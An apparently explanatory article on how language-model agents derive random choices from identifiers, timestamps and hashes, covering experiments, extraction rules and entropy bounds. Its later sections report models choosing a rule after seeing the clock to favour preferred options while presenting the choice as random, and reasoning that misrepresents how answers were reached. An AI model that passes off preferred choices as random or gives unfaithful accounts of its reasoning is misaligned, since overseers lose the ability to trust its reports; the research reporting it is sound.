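# How AI agents improvise random choices from timestamps, identifiers and hashes in their input

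## How an input can stand in for a coin

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, reads a task and decides what to do. Some tasks call for a random choice. A company may want its agents to send a random share of transactions to a human auditor, or agents that cannot talk to each other may need to spread out over several servers. A conventional program would call a random-number generator, but an agent often has no such tool. It does have its input (also called its context), which is everything the model reads before it chooses, including the operator's standing instructions, the text of the task, and any dates, record numbers and earlier messages that come with it. If the agent picks part of that input and computes its choice from it, that part is an *improvised seed*, a source of randomness that nobody supplied for the purpose.

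A support desk might tell an agent to pass one in three incoming tickets, at random, to a second reviewer. The agent can't roll a die, but if a ticket has the identifier 2D71, it can read that as a number, divide by three, and pass the ticket on if there is no remainder. If the desk's identifiers are well scattered, this sends about a third of all tickets to the second reviewer, with no pattern that the staff would notice.

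A language model already has chance built in, but it applies to tokens, pieces of text about a word long or shorter, while an instruction to choose at random concerns actions. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws the next one from that distribution, which is called *token sampling*. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the likeliest token, and at a temperature of zero no chance remains. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the first draw cannot decide between them. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps may commit the model to a choice before the answer is sampled. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models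 to mix two options in unequal proportions. Once they had reasoned about it, they nearly always took the option they were supposed to choose more often.

A model can describe the required distribution correctly and still fail to draw from it. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore attributes the failure to execution rather than knowledge. Arithmetic is less of a problem. When Gu and colleagues gave strong models a random number, the models could usually convert it into a draw from the requested distribution, though they could fail when the conversion was complicated. The models still need a random number to start from, and a string like 2D71 looks very much like one.

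### A formula for the choice

Call one run of a model a *copy*, and let *a*ᵢ be 1 if copy *i* acts and 0 if it does not. Then

*a*ᵢ = *f*(*X*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ)

where *X*ᵢ is the copy's input, *R*ᵢ is its token-sampling noise (all the random draws made while it wrote its reasoning and its answer), and *f* is the model's behaviour, the temperature setting included. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, write a model's output in much the same way, as a function of the prompt, the temperature and a random seed for the sampler. Copies of one model under the same settings share *f*. The formula also assumes that their noise is separate, so that *R*₁ carries no information about *R*₂ or about either input. That is a reasonable default for ordinary calls to a model, though an operator who fixed the sampler's seed would break it.

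For a given input *x*, a copy acts with some probability *p*(*x*), due to the noise alone. If the agent's target rate (the probability with which it is meant to act) is *q*, an ideal coin inside the model would give *p*(*x*) = *q* for every input. An agent that strictly divides the ticket number by three has *p*(*x*) = 1 for some tickets and *p*(*x*) = 0 for the rest, and the noise has no influence. Many behaviours could fall between these two cases. For example, the noise might determine which field the model uses, or what it does with the field, and the field would then determine the rest.

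The formula also separates the improvised seed from the similar method in *String Seed of Thought*, which prompts the model to write down a random string and then compute its choice from that string. Those strings vary largely because of *R*, whereas an agent that uses a ticket number takes its string from *X*. The computation that follows may be identical. Neither source is guaranteed to be unbiased. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* attributes biased and correlated choices to recurring patterns in the strings models invent.

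### Rate, independence and unpredictability

In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) list three properties that a random selection can have and observe that a policy may need all of them or only some.

- *The right rate.* Over the inputs that actually occur, the agent acts with probability *q*.
- *Independence.* Knowing one copy's choice tells nothing about another's. For two copies at rate *q*, both then act with probability *q*².
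- *Unpredictability.* An observer with some stated knowledge cannot guess the choice better than the rate alone allows. At a rate of one third, someone who always guesses "does not act" is already right two times in three, so that is the figure to beat.

An example with two copies of an agent, each meant to act one time in three, is enough to show how these differ. The observer in the last column of the table can read any identifiers the agents use, knows how they use them, and tries to guess what the first copy will do.

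| How the two copies choose | Both act | Exactly one acts | Neither acts | Observer guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate random number for each, from outside the model | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| One random identifier, which both copies read | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | always |
| A separate random identifier for each | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | always |
| A separate fair coin for each | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

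When the two copies share one identifier, each still acts exactly a third of the time, so a supervisor who checks the two rates will find nothing wrong. But the copies always make the same choice, so one can never look at a server while the other does something else. Giving each copy its own identifier fixes this completely, and the counts then match those from outside random numbers in every cell. Only an observer who can read the identifiers could tell the difference, and that observer could predict every choice. Fair coins are independent and as hard to guess as a two-way choice can be, but they make each copy act half the time instead of a third.

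Whether a choice is predictable depends on what the observer knows. Suppose two copies of an agent use the same method to choose from the same random identifier, which outsiders can't see. An outsider can't predict the first copy's choice. But an outsider who sees that choice, and knows that the copies share an identifier and a method, can predict the second copy's choice.

### What the fields encode

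Agents see many fields that could stand in for a coin. Ezaki and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of widely used tools and found sequence numbers, timestamps and long random-looking strings. An agent can often read these fields even when it is only supposed to act on the record they label.

A timestamp records when an event happened, to whatever precision the system uses. Published examples of system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to a model) sometimes include the current date but not the time of day. The workplace chat service Slack labels each message with an identifier based partly on Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970.

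Counters number items in the order they were created. GitHub uses one for the issues in a code repository, and the help-desk system Zendesk uses one for its tickets.

Universally unique identifiers, or UUIDs, are 128-bit labels that any machine can generate without asking a central registry. The internet standard for them, *RFC 9562* by Davis, Peabody and Leach, allows software to treat a UUID as one very large whole number, but text normally shows it as 32 hexadecimal digits (base sixteen, with A to F for ten to fifteen) in groups separated by hyphens. A version 4 UUID is random or pseudorandom apart from a few fixed bits that mark the format, so it encodes nothing about the record. Version 7 starts with the creation time in milliseconds, and random bits typically fill most of the rest. *Universally Unique Lexicographically Sortable Identifier* proposes an alternative, the ULID, which also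 puts the time before random bits and is written in 26 characters. Some services combine more components, such as the chat platform Discord, whose identifiers contain a time, a number for the machine process that issued them, and a sequence number.

A content hash is a short, fixed-length string that a function computes from a text of any length. The string looks scrambled, but the same text always gives the same string, so the hash adds no randomness. Software computes UUID versions 3 and 5 in the same way, from a name.

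Plain text can also supply a number. Even a subject line with no digits has a length, and computers store each of its characters as a number (65 for a capital A). In one of the models that Ezaki and colleagues tested, choices correlated with slight features like these.

### From a field to a decision

An *extraction rule* is the computation that turns a seed into a choice. The ticket identifier 2D71 can illustrate three such rules, with a target rate of one third.

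Under the *residue rule*, an agent with a target rate of one in *n* reads the identifier as a whole number and acts if that number is divisible by *n*. Here *n* is three. The hexadecimal identifier 2D71 equals 2 × 4,096 + 13 × 256 + 7 × 16 + 1 = 11,633, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by three, so the agent does not pass the ticket on.

The *threshold rule* is based on how far up its range of possible values the identifier lies. Four hexadecimal digits allow 65,536 values, so the identifier's *value fraction* is 11,633 / 65,536, or about 0.18. This is below one third, so the agent passes the ticket on.

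A third rule adds up the character codes and ignores the numerical value. The characters 2, D, 7 and 1 have the codes 50, 68, 55 and 49, which sum to 222. That is divisible by three, so the agent passes the ticket on. If another screen in the same company shows the same identifier in lowercase, as 2d71, the result changes. A small d has the code 100 instead of 68, so the sum is 254, the remainder is 2, and the ticket stays where it is.

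The answer in small letters matches that of the residue rule because the codes of the characters 0 to 9 and a to f happen to leave the same remainders on division by three as the digits they stand for. The codes of the capitals A to F do not. Sixteen leaves a remainder of 1 on division by three, so a hexadecimal number always leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits, as Ezaki and colleagues note. When the rate is one third, the two rules therefore agree on every identifier written in small letters, and someone who saw only the agent's choices could not tell which rule it had used.

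The residue and threshold rules, by contrast, are almost independent. Each selects 21,846 of the 65,536 possible identifiers, just over a third, but they agree on only about five identifiers in nine, the rate expected from two independent draws that each select with probability one third. Two copies that read the same field can therefore make different choices unless they also apply the same rule to it.

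A threshold works for any target rate, but plain divisibility works only for rates of the form one over a whole number. For a 1% rate, an agent can act when the number is divisible by 100. A 40% rate needs a further step, such as dividing by five and acting on two of the five possible remainders. Misaki and Akiba found that models mainly used two methods to process strings they had made up themselves. One was to add up the character codes and take a remainder. The other was a rolling hash, which multiplies each code by a successive power of some base before adding, so the order of the characters generally affects the result. The plain sum ignores order, so 2D71 and 17D2 must give the same answer.

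### Parallel, forked and forgetful copies

Whether copies get the same seed depends on how they became separate. *Parallel copies* are runs that an operator starts side by side. At the support desk, each copy has its own ticket, but all read the same date. If they use the ticket identifier as the seed, their seeds differ. If they instead divide the day of the month by three, every ticket goes to the second reviewer on 9 October and none does on the 10th.

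*Forked copies* begin as one conversation, which the operator duplicates and continues in separate branches. Everything before the fork is in the input of every branch. In the notation above, *X*₁ = (*H*, *B*₁) and *X*₂ = (*H*, *B*₂), where *H* is the common history and each *B* is what that branch has added since. Suppose the model wrote down a random string before the fork. The string was originally a product of *R*, but after the fork it is part of *H*. Two branches that compute a choice from it therefore use the same seed, just as if they had read the same ticket number.

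A *forgetful agent* meets the same decision twice and has no record of the first occasion. Gu and colleagues describe separate calls with no shared state as the typical way to deploy language models, and a program that repeats a request after a lost connection also creates this situation. Only one run exists at a time, but the formula treats the two occasions as two copies with the same behaviour *f*, fresh noise, and inputs that differ at most in details like the time. The agent will make the same choice both times if its seed is the ticket identifier and its extraction rule is stable, but it may choose differently if its seed is the time of day. An agent with a memory faces a different problem, because its earlier choice is part of its input. It can reach a rate of one half by alternating on purpose, but then each choice depends on the one before.

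## What models do with an identifier they find

*Frontier models can take actions at low probabilities* (Serrano, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reported that language models sometimes compute a choice from an identifier in their input without being told to. In late September 2026, Ezaki and colleagues then tested six models whose weights are not public to find out which rule each one follows, how closely, and what in the prompt triggers it. The models were GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic.

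### The group task

In the main task, each agent belongs to a group and chooses whether to participate. The members can't communicate or see each other's choices, but they share the goal of minimizing the expected loss (*f* − *q*)², where *f* is the fraction of the group that participates and *q* is the target. If the target is one third, the loss is 1/9 when nobody participates and 4/9 when everybody does.

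The prompt contains no request to randomize, and the target appears only inside the formula. Still, random choice is a sensible response. If each of *n* agents participates independently with probability *p*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*p* − *q*)²

The term on the left comes from chance variation in the number of participants, and it shrinks as the group grows. The term on the right is the penalty for a wrong average rate. Four independent agents that each participate with probability one third have an expected loss of 1/18, half the loss when nobody participates. A rate of 5/18 would lower the expected loss slightly, and agreeing to send exactly one member would reduce it to 1/144. These agents had no way to make such an agreement and did not know how many of them there were.

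The prompt also included some "task information", including an irrelevant subject line about stationery, such as a coral notebook with a wisteria motif, and a field called agent_id. The field held a version 4 UUID, usually without hyphens, and the prompt didn't explain its purpose. The agent answered A or B. The researchers varied which letter meant participation and which option came first, so that a preference for a letter or position would not be mistaken for a response to the identifier.

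Without an identifier, some models hardly vary their answers. In a preliminary screen with a target participation rate of one third, the two Gemini models never participated in 896 answers to prompts without an identifier, and Claude never did in 320 answers with reasoning on. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) reports the same behavior in a different task. Four models received a rule from physics that sets a probability for each of two options, and all four always chose the likelier one. One reply read, "I have no random number generator here, so I took the more likely outcome".

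### Thresholds and remainders

The screen suggested two candidates, the threshold rule (a value fraction below *q*) and the residue rule (divisibility by 1/*q*). To separate them, Ezaki and colleagues selected 64 identifiers, of which 16 satisfy both rules at a target of one third, 16 satisfy only the threshold rule, 16 only the residue rule, and 16 neither. A random sample would have been less useful, because about four in nine identifiers would satisfy neither rule and only one in nine both.

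A rule's *effect* is the participation rate when the rule predicts participation, minus the rate when it predicts the opposite. If a model participates on 30 of the 32 identifiers below one third and on 3 of the 32 above it, its threshold effect is 30/32 − 3/32, or about 0.84. The effect is 1 if a model always follows the rule and 0 if it ignores the rule. With this set of identifiers, a model that perfectly followed the threshold rule at one third would have a residue effect of exactly zero, so neither rule can be mistaken for the other.

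The researchers tested ten settings, each combining a model with an amount of reasoning before it answers. In each setting, the model judged all 64 identifiers at targets of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The table shows the effects averaged over the four targets.

| Setting | Threshold effect | Residue effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.70 | −0.09 |
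| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.68 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna, high reasoning | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, maximum reasoning | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In all seven settings with reasoning, the models' choices depended on the identifier. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the identifiers 2,000 times, effects as large as the real ones almost never appeared (p ≤ 0.001). Sol and the Gemini models used thresholds, GPT-5.4 mini used remainders, and Luna mixed the two. Claude's average was low, but its residue effect was 0.50 at a target of one third. At one quarter and one fifth, it rarely participated, whatever the identifier.

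The three settings without reasoning followed neither rule, and Claude gave every identifier the same answer at each target. But models that reasoned more did not consistently follow a rule more closely. Sol used a median of 126 reasoning tokens per answer, while GPT-5.4 mini used 4,042 and showed a much smaller effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash used nearly nine times as many tokens at its high setting as at its low one, with almost the same result.

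One possible reason is that the threshold is easier to check. One third is 0.555… in hexadecimal, so an identifier that starts with 0 to 4 is below the threshold and one that starts with 6 or higher is above it. Later digits matter only if the first is 5. Divisibility by three depends on all 32 digits, and a single mistake in adding them can change the answer. Such mistakes may account for some of GPT-5.4 mini's weak effect, though the model may also apply the residue rule only some of the time, or use a different rule that partly overlaps with it.

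The researchers did not set the temperature, and the reported value for OpenAI's models was 1, so token sampling could vary the answers. For targets below one half, sampling had little influence on Sol and the Gemini models, whose choices depended mostly on the identifier.

### Why one half is different

Ezaki and colleagues had predicted that each threshold-following setting would have an effect of at least 0.4 at every target. All four fell short at the target of one half, where Sol's effect was 0.33 and those of the three Gemini settings were negligible, between −0.10 and 0.04. The averages in the table include this target, so they understate how closely the models followed thresholds at the other three. Over those three targets, the average effect is about 0.8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and about 0.95 for the other three settings.

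The models seem to have looked at whether the identifier was even or odd. Developers supply short summaries of some models' reasoning. Even or odd numbers came up in 80% of these summaries when the target was one half, and in 12% when it was one third. This is a natural shortcut, since the last digit of an identifier shows whether it is even.

But the models did not simply switch to the residue rule. If a setting participated on exactly the even identifiers at the one-half target and ignored divisibility at the other targets, its average residue effect would be 0.25. The four settings averaged between −0.09 and 0.11. The models may have tied even and odd to the letters, for example A for even and B for odd. Since A meant participation only half the time, even and odd identifiers would then have the same participation rate, and neither effect would reflect this rule.

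Many rules of this kind can produce a target of one half. Low or high, even or odd, and A or B each split the identifiers or the options into equal halves, and nothing in the task favours one split over another. Even odds also make it easy to mistake a fixed habit for a random choice. Foster had models play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. With prizes that favoured neither option, Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each took the option listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies when they played the side that wins on a match. Foster varied the order, so each option still received about half the choices overall.

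### The name of the field

The field name agent_id suggests the identifier belongs to the agent that reads it. To test whether this matters, Ezaki and colleagues gave Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash the same 64 identifiers at a target of one third, but renamed the field record_id. The threshold effect fell from 0.84 to 0.38 for Sol and from 0.94 to 0.25 for Gemini.

The researchers also suspected the last sentence of the prompt, which asked for a choice "based on the information available" and could sound like an invitation to use the identifier. Removing only those words left the effect at 0.84 for both models, so the invitation was at most a small part of the explanation. With both changes, the effects were 0.41 and 0.28. The researchers had predicted that each model's 95% confidence interval would lie entirely above 0.3, but neither did.

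The digits and the arithmetic were the same under both names, so the difference must come from what the name implies. An agent can reasonably assume that its colleagues have different agent identifiers, so a threshold would divide the group. A record identifier might be the same for everyone, and a threshold would then lead them all to make the same choice. The summaries give this explanation some support. None of Sol's 73 summaries under the original name mentioned a shared or identical identifier, record or prompt, but 24% did with both changes. In a later test, the prompt contained both fields, and the two models based their choices on the agent's own identifier, with effects of 0.76 and 0.72.

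A rule measured under one field name may therefore be stronger or weaker under another. This matters because agents at work mostly see the identifiers of tickets, issues and messages. The effect under record_id was still well above zero, though, and Sol also used thresholds on request identifiers in a separate audit task that did ask for a random selection.

### Choices that follow a subject line

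Sol's choices could depend on the input even when the prompt contained no identifier. In one series of tests, Ezaki and colleagues gave it the group task in Japanese, with a subject line, also in Japanese, as the only task information. After collecting the answers, they examined about 20 features of the subject lines and kept two that were associated with participation. These were a length divisible by three and a first character whose numerical code is divisible by three.

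A search through 20 features is likely to find something by chance, so the researchers repeated the test on new subject lines. Sol's participation rate was 0.43 higher on lines with either feature than on lines with neither. The difference disappeared when they turned reasoning off or used English prompts and subject lines (−0.01 in each case). Three new runs in Japanese gave a pooled estimate of 0.37 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.55). The difference was 0.09 in Chinese and close to zero in Korean and German.

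It is less certain that Sol was doing arithmetic on the text. Every subject line began with one of 32 colour names, and the first-character feature held for five of them. Sol may have responded to those five words for a reason unrelated to their codes. The new runs do show that irrelevant text can sway Sol's choices in this setting.

### What reasoning summaries can settle

The threshold and residue rules describe behaviour, and more than one internal procedure could produce either of them. A model might compare the leading digit with a cut-off, or first convert several digits to a decimal fraction. To check divisibility by three or five, it might divide the whole number or the sum of its hexadecimal digits. Both methods give the same remainder, so the model's choices can't show which one it used. Ezaki and colleagues therefore call the rules behavioural hypotheses and make no claim about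 the algorithms inside the models.

Outsiders can seldom read all of a model's reasoning. OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. In the study of the 64 identifiers, Ezaki and colleagues received summaries for 314 of Sol's 640 answers and requested none from Luna or GPT-5.4 mini. Claude's summaries fit its behaviour. At a target of one third, the one at which Claude followed the residue rule, 64% of its summaries mentioned remainders and half mentioned digit sums. However, the researchers counted these mentions by keyword, and no human readers checked them.

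Even a full record of the reasoning might mislead. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning can persuade readers while misrepresenting how the model reached its decision. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a study in which Anthropic traced the internal circuits of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found cases where it wrote plausible steps that were not how it had computed its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt and models often followed it without mentioning it.

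The same review cites evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. If so, reasoning summaries should be more reliable when a model chooses by remainder than when it chooses by threshold. A model probably has to write out some steps to add up 32 digits, but it can compare a leading digit with a threshold without writing anything.

A model can also describe its rule accurately and still mislead, if it chose the rule after seeing the number to get the result it preferred. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities and gave them a tool that returned the current time to a millionth of a second. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used the tool every time, yet its choices still leaned towards the activities it had rated more highly in separate conversations. The correlation between rating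 and selection was 0.53 with the clock, 0.82 with no tool and 0.14 with a coin-flip tool. GPT-5.5 often chose a rule only after seeing the time, so it could choose one that selected the activity it preferred. Models mostly presented such choices as random.

An agent that improvises a seed is even more exposed to this problem because the identifier is in its prompt from the start. A single answer with a tidy explanation (the number is even, so participate) doesn't show whether the model would have used the same rule on an odd number. The measurements by Ezaki and colleagues are better evidence because they compare choices across many identifiers. A model that kept changing its rule to reach a preferred answer would not show a threshold effect near 0.95.

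### How far the results reach

All of these were single decisions on synthetic inputs, made without tools or earlier messages. Agents in real use have longer prompts with many more fields, and may well use a different field or none. Most of the studies used one prompt wording, each ran only once, and the tests of field names covered only two models. Only GPT-5.4 mini was identified by a dated version, so a developer could change the model behind any of the other names, and the rule might change with it. Ezaki and colleagues have published their records, so others can check the analysis even if the models' behavior changes.

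The researchers fixed 89 predictions before collecting the relevant data but did not register them with an outside body. Twenty-one failed, including four about threshold effects at a target of one half, four about subject lines, and one that Luna would use remainders alone. The success rate is weak evidence of how reliable the rules are, because many of the predictions overlap and the researchers judged some of them nearly certain to succeed.

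## The case that private input is as good as a coin

An agent that strictly follows a threshold rule makes the same choice every time it reads the same identifier, but that choice can still be random in the way a coin toss is. Physics determines how a coin lands, and people accept the result as random because nobody can predict it. A fixed rule applied to an identifier can replace a coin toss if nobody else knows the identifier and it has nothing to do with the decision.

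### Why others can't tell a private rule from a coin

Game theorists studied a version of this question long before language models existed. Suppose a company decides whether to audit an expense claim, and an employee decides whether to pad it. Padding earns the employee 1 if there is no audit and costs 2 if there is one. An audit costs the company 1 and saves it 4 if the claim is padded. If either side were predictable, the other would take advantage, so in the only equilibrium both sides use *mixed strategies*, meaning they choose with fixed probabilities. The company audits a third of claims, because padding then earns nothing on average (2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0). The employee pads a quarter of them, because an audit then saves 1 on average, which is what it costs.

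At these rates, however, both sides are indifferent between their options, so it is unclear why either would choose with the right probability. John Harsanyi's *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (1973) gave an answer that economists now call *purification*. He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only that player can see. In the example, the cost of an audit might lie anywhere between 0.99 and 1.01, depending on how busy the auditor is, and the employee's gain from padding might vary by the same amount. Now each side almost always has one best choice. In equilibrium, the auditor audits whenever the cost is below a cut-off, which happens for 33.5% of claims, and the employee pads 24.9% of claims. With variations ten times as large, the rates are 35.0% and 24.3%. As the variations shrink, the rates approach one third and one quarter, and Harsanyi proved that mixed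 equilibria can be approximated this way in almost all games.

The auditor in this example decides without tossing a coin, using a threshold rule with the day's workload in place of an identifier. To the employee, the decision looks like a one-in-three chance of an audit.

Harsanyi's private information has a small effect on payoffs. Ariel Rubinstein's *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991) discusses a broader reading of mixed strategies, in which a choice may depend on private information that is left out of the model of the game and doesn't affect payoffs. An agent instructed to choose at random has good reason to use such irrelevant information, because anything relevant could bias the selection, though a human auditor might find this strange.

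The argument fits in one line. Let *X* be the company's private information, *g* its rule, and *u*(*a*, *b*) the employee's payoff when the company does *a* and the employee does *b*. The employee's expected payoff from *b* is

Σₐ P(*g*(*X*) = *a*) · *u*(*a*, *b*)

where P is the probability given everything the employee knows. *X* matters only through these probabilities. If they equal the target rates, the employee faces exactly the same prospects as against a coin, even if the employee knows the rule *g*.

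The same reasoning applies to copies of an agent. If each copy reads its own independent identifier, their choices are independent too, even at a temperature of zero. This fits Ezaki and colleagues' finding that groups of agents with private identifiers did about as well as independent draws would. They also estimate that, with uniformly random identifiers and a target of one third, agents in the four settings where they followed thresholds would participate between 29% and 33% of the time.

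The requirement that the input be irrelevant to the choice is stricter than it sounds. At the support desk, a ticket's arrival time can be related to its content. If refund requests come mostly at night, a rule that selects tickets from the first eight hours of the day will send the reviewer too many refunds. The rule may still select one third of all tickets, but the choice is not random in the way the desk intended. A rule that uses only the seconds of the arrival time would probably avoid this.

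### How much randomness a field contains

A field can be private and still vary too little to replace a coin. Cryptographers measure how hard a value is to guess by its *min-entropy*. If the most likely value of a field has probability *p*, the field's min-entropy is −log₂ *p* bits. An observer who makes one guess at a field with *k* bits of min-entropy is right with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

Suppose an observer knows the hour in which an agent started, and each of the 3,600 seconds in that hour is equally likely. The start time then has log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8, bits of min-entropy. If half of all runs began exactly on the hour, the min-entropy would fall to one bit, however scattered the other start times were. Min-entropy depends only on the most likely value because an average over all values would obscure how easily an observer could guess the start time.

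The *leftover hash lemma*, which Misaki and Akiba take from work by Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby (1989), gives the quality of the choices that one can extract from such a field. It uses a family of hash functions with the property that any two different inputs rarely give the same output. If one picks a function from the family at random, the chance of such a collision must be no higher than one over the number of possible outputs. For a field with *k* bits of min-entropy and an output of *m* bits, the lemma states that

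distance from uniform ≤ ½ · 2^(−(*k* − *m*)/2)

The distance here is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a single output bit, it is the difference between the chance of a 1 and one half. The start time has 11.8 bits, so the bound for one output bit is ½ · 2^(−5.4), or about 0.012. On average over the hash functions, hashing the start time therefore gives a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.488 and 0.512. The bound holds even if an observer knows the hash function, so only the start time has to be secret.

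One suitable family of functions multiplies the input by a number *a*, adds a number *b*, and takes the remainder after division by a prime larger than any input. It then divides that remainder by the number of options and takes the remainder again. For start times, the prime could be 3,607. With *a* = 1,234 and *b* = 567, a start 2,000 seconds into the hour gives 2,468,567, which leaves a remainder of 1,379 when divided by 3,607. Since 1,379 is odd, the output bit is 1. Misaki and Akiba consider such functions simple enough for a language model to pick and apply.

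Rare actions need a field with much more entropy. For *M* equally likely outcomes, the bound is ½ · √(*M* · 2⁻ᵏ). An agent that should act one time in a hundred could hash its start time to a number from 0 to 99 and act on 0. The bound is then 0.083, more than eight times the intended rate, which is too loose to be useful. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take a field with 25 million equally likely values, or 24.6 bits. A version 4 UUID has 122 random bits, which is more than enough.

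The characters of a field can be uneven and depend on each other. Misaki and Akiba apply the lemma to strings in which every character keeps some minimum chance of appearing, whatever came before it. If this minimum is 1% for each of the 16 hexadecimal digits, an observer who has seen the earlier digits might guess the next one correctly up to 85% of the time. Even so, 32 digits are enough to bring a choice among three options within 0.005 of uniform, on average over the hash functions.

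Gu and colleagues tested the clock as a seed. They let Gemini models write and run Python code that called a random-number generator, but strong biases remained. The researchers suspected that the code tool was setting the generator's seed itself. They then told the models to use the current time as the seed. Gemini 3 Pro usually did so and became the most reliable of the three models at drawing from a distribution with the tool. The researchers expect the bias to return when several draws happen at the same moment, because those draws would share a seed.

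### Rules that nobody drew at random

The lemma assumes that someone picks the hash function at random, independently of the field. An improvising agent instead uses whatever rule comes to mind, and no single rule works for every field.

Any rule that uses the start second to choose between two outcomes divides the 3,600 seconds in an hour into two groups, and at least one group contains 1,800 or more. If the agent starts at a uniformly random second from that group, its choice never varies, although the start time still has at least 10.8 bits of min-entropy. This could happen by accident if a scheduler started jobs only on even seconds and the agent chose by whether the second was even or odd. A threshold rule has a similar problem with version 7 UUIDs, because the UUID's value as a fraction of the maximum depends mostly on its first digits, which encode the time.

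So the lemma gives no guarantee for an improvised rule, but it does imply that bad rules are uncommon within the family. For a single bit from the start time, the distance averages at most 0.012, so at most one function in ten can have a distance above 0.12. An agent that always used the same function from the family would probably be fine, provided it chose the function without knowing the start time. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke this condition by reading the clock before it settled on a rule.

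Some fixed rules also have guarantees of their own, for fields with a more restricted structure. Misaki and Akiba prove one for the *sum-modulo* rule, the remainder of the summed character codes on division by the number of options *M*. They assume that the characters are independent and, in the simpler version of the theorem, that *M* is prime. Let *d*ᵢ be the distance from uniform of the *i*th character's own remainder. Then

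distance of the sum from uniform ≤ ½ · √(*M* − 1) · (2*d*₁)(2*d*₂)…(2*d*ₙ)

Every character with a distance below one half makes the product smaller. Suppose five characters each have an odd code with probability 0.7, so each *d*ᵢ is 0.2. The sum of two codes is even with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the sum of three is odd with probability 0.532. For all five, the bound is ½ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.005, so the sum is as good as a coin that lands on one side 50.5% of the time. For three options, suppose each code, when divided by three, leaves one remainder half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. The sum of five codes is then within 0.003 of uniform.

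The guarantee holds for one fixed rule, with no random choice of function, but it requires independence. Some numbering systems add a check digit to catch typing errors. If the check digit makes all the digits add up to a multiple of ten, their sum is always even. Each digit's character code is 48 more than the digit, so the sum of the codes is also always even. An agent that chose by whether the sum of the codes is even or odd would always make the same choice, even if the other digits were perfectly random. Fixed characters, such as the "TKT" in front of a ticket number, do no harm because they shift every sum by the same amount.

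None of this matters much when identifiers are uniformly random, because any rule that selects a third of the possible values will make the agent act a third of the time. Most of the rules that models followed in tests by Ezaki and colleagues come close to this, and a version 4 UUID is almost uniform. The case for private input is therefore strongest when an agent gets a fresh random identifier for each decision and nobody else sees it.

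### Choices from a string the model writes itself

The best evidence that models can carry out such a computation comes from *String Seed of Thought*, which Misaki and Akiba of Sakana AI presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their prompt tells a model to first write a random string with no obvious pattern, use the whole string for any random decision, and show how it gets from the string to the answer. They say writing out this last step is vital, because a reasoning model may otherwise invent a derivation without using the string.

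They tested five models, each with and without these instructions. Each model answered every task 100 times in separate runs, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The table gives results for three of the five tasks. The scores are Jensen–Shannon divergences multiplied by 1,000, which measure how far the answers were from the target distribution. A perfect match scores zero.

| Model | Coin with 30% heads | Three equal options | Nine options, one at 36% |
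|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 → 3.5 | 136.0 → 15.3 | 297.3 → 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 → 9.6 | 60.6 → 7.1 | 290.3 → 34.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 → 13.1 | 67.1 → 10.3 | 61.6 → 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 → 2.5 | 104.6 → 1.8 | 260.6 → 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 → 1.5 | 106.3 → 5.0 | 138.2 → 18.1 |
| Pseudo-random generator | 1.9 | 3.4 | 13.7 |

Each arrow points from the score without a string to the score with one. The generator doesn't reach zero because 100 draws rarely match the target exactly. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came so close to the generator's scores that the remaining differences may be chance. GPT-4o scored 117.3 without a string because it answered "tails" every time when tails had a probability of 70%.

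To see how the models chose, the researchers had another model classify 1,200 of DeepSeek-R1's answers. DeepSeek-R1 mostly used the sum-modulo rule when all options were equally likely, and often switched to a rolling hash when they weren't. In one example, it had to choose heads with probability 0.3. For each character in a string of about 30, it multiplied the running number by 256, added the character's code and kept the last two digits. It ended at 29, which is below 30, so it answered "heads".

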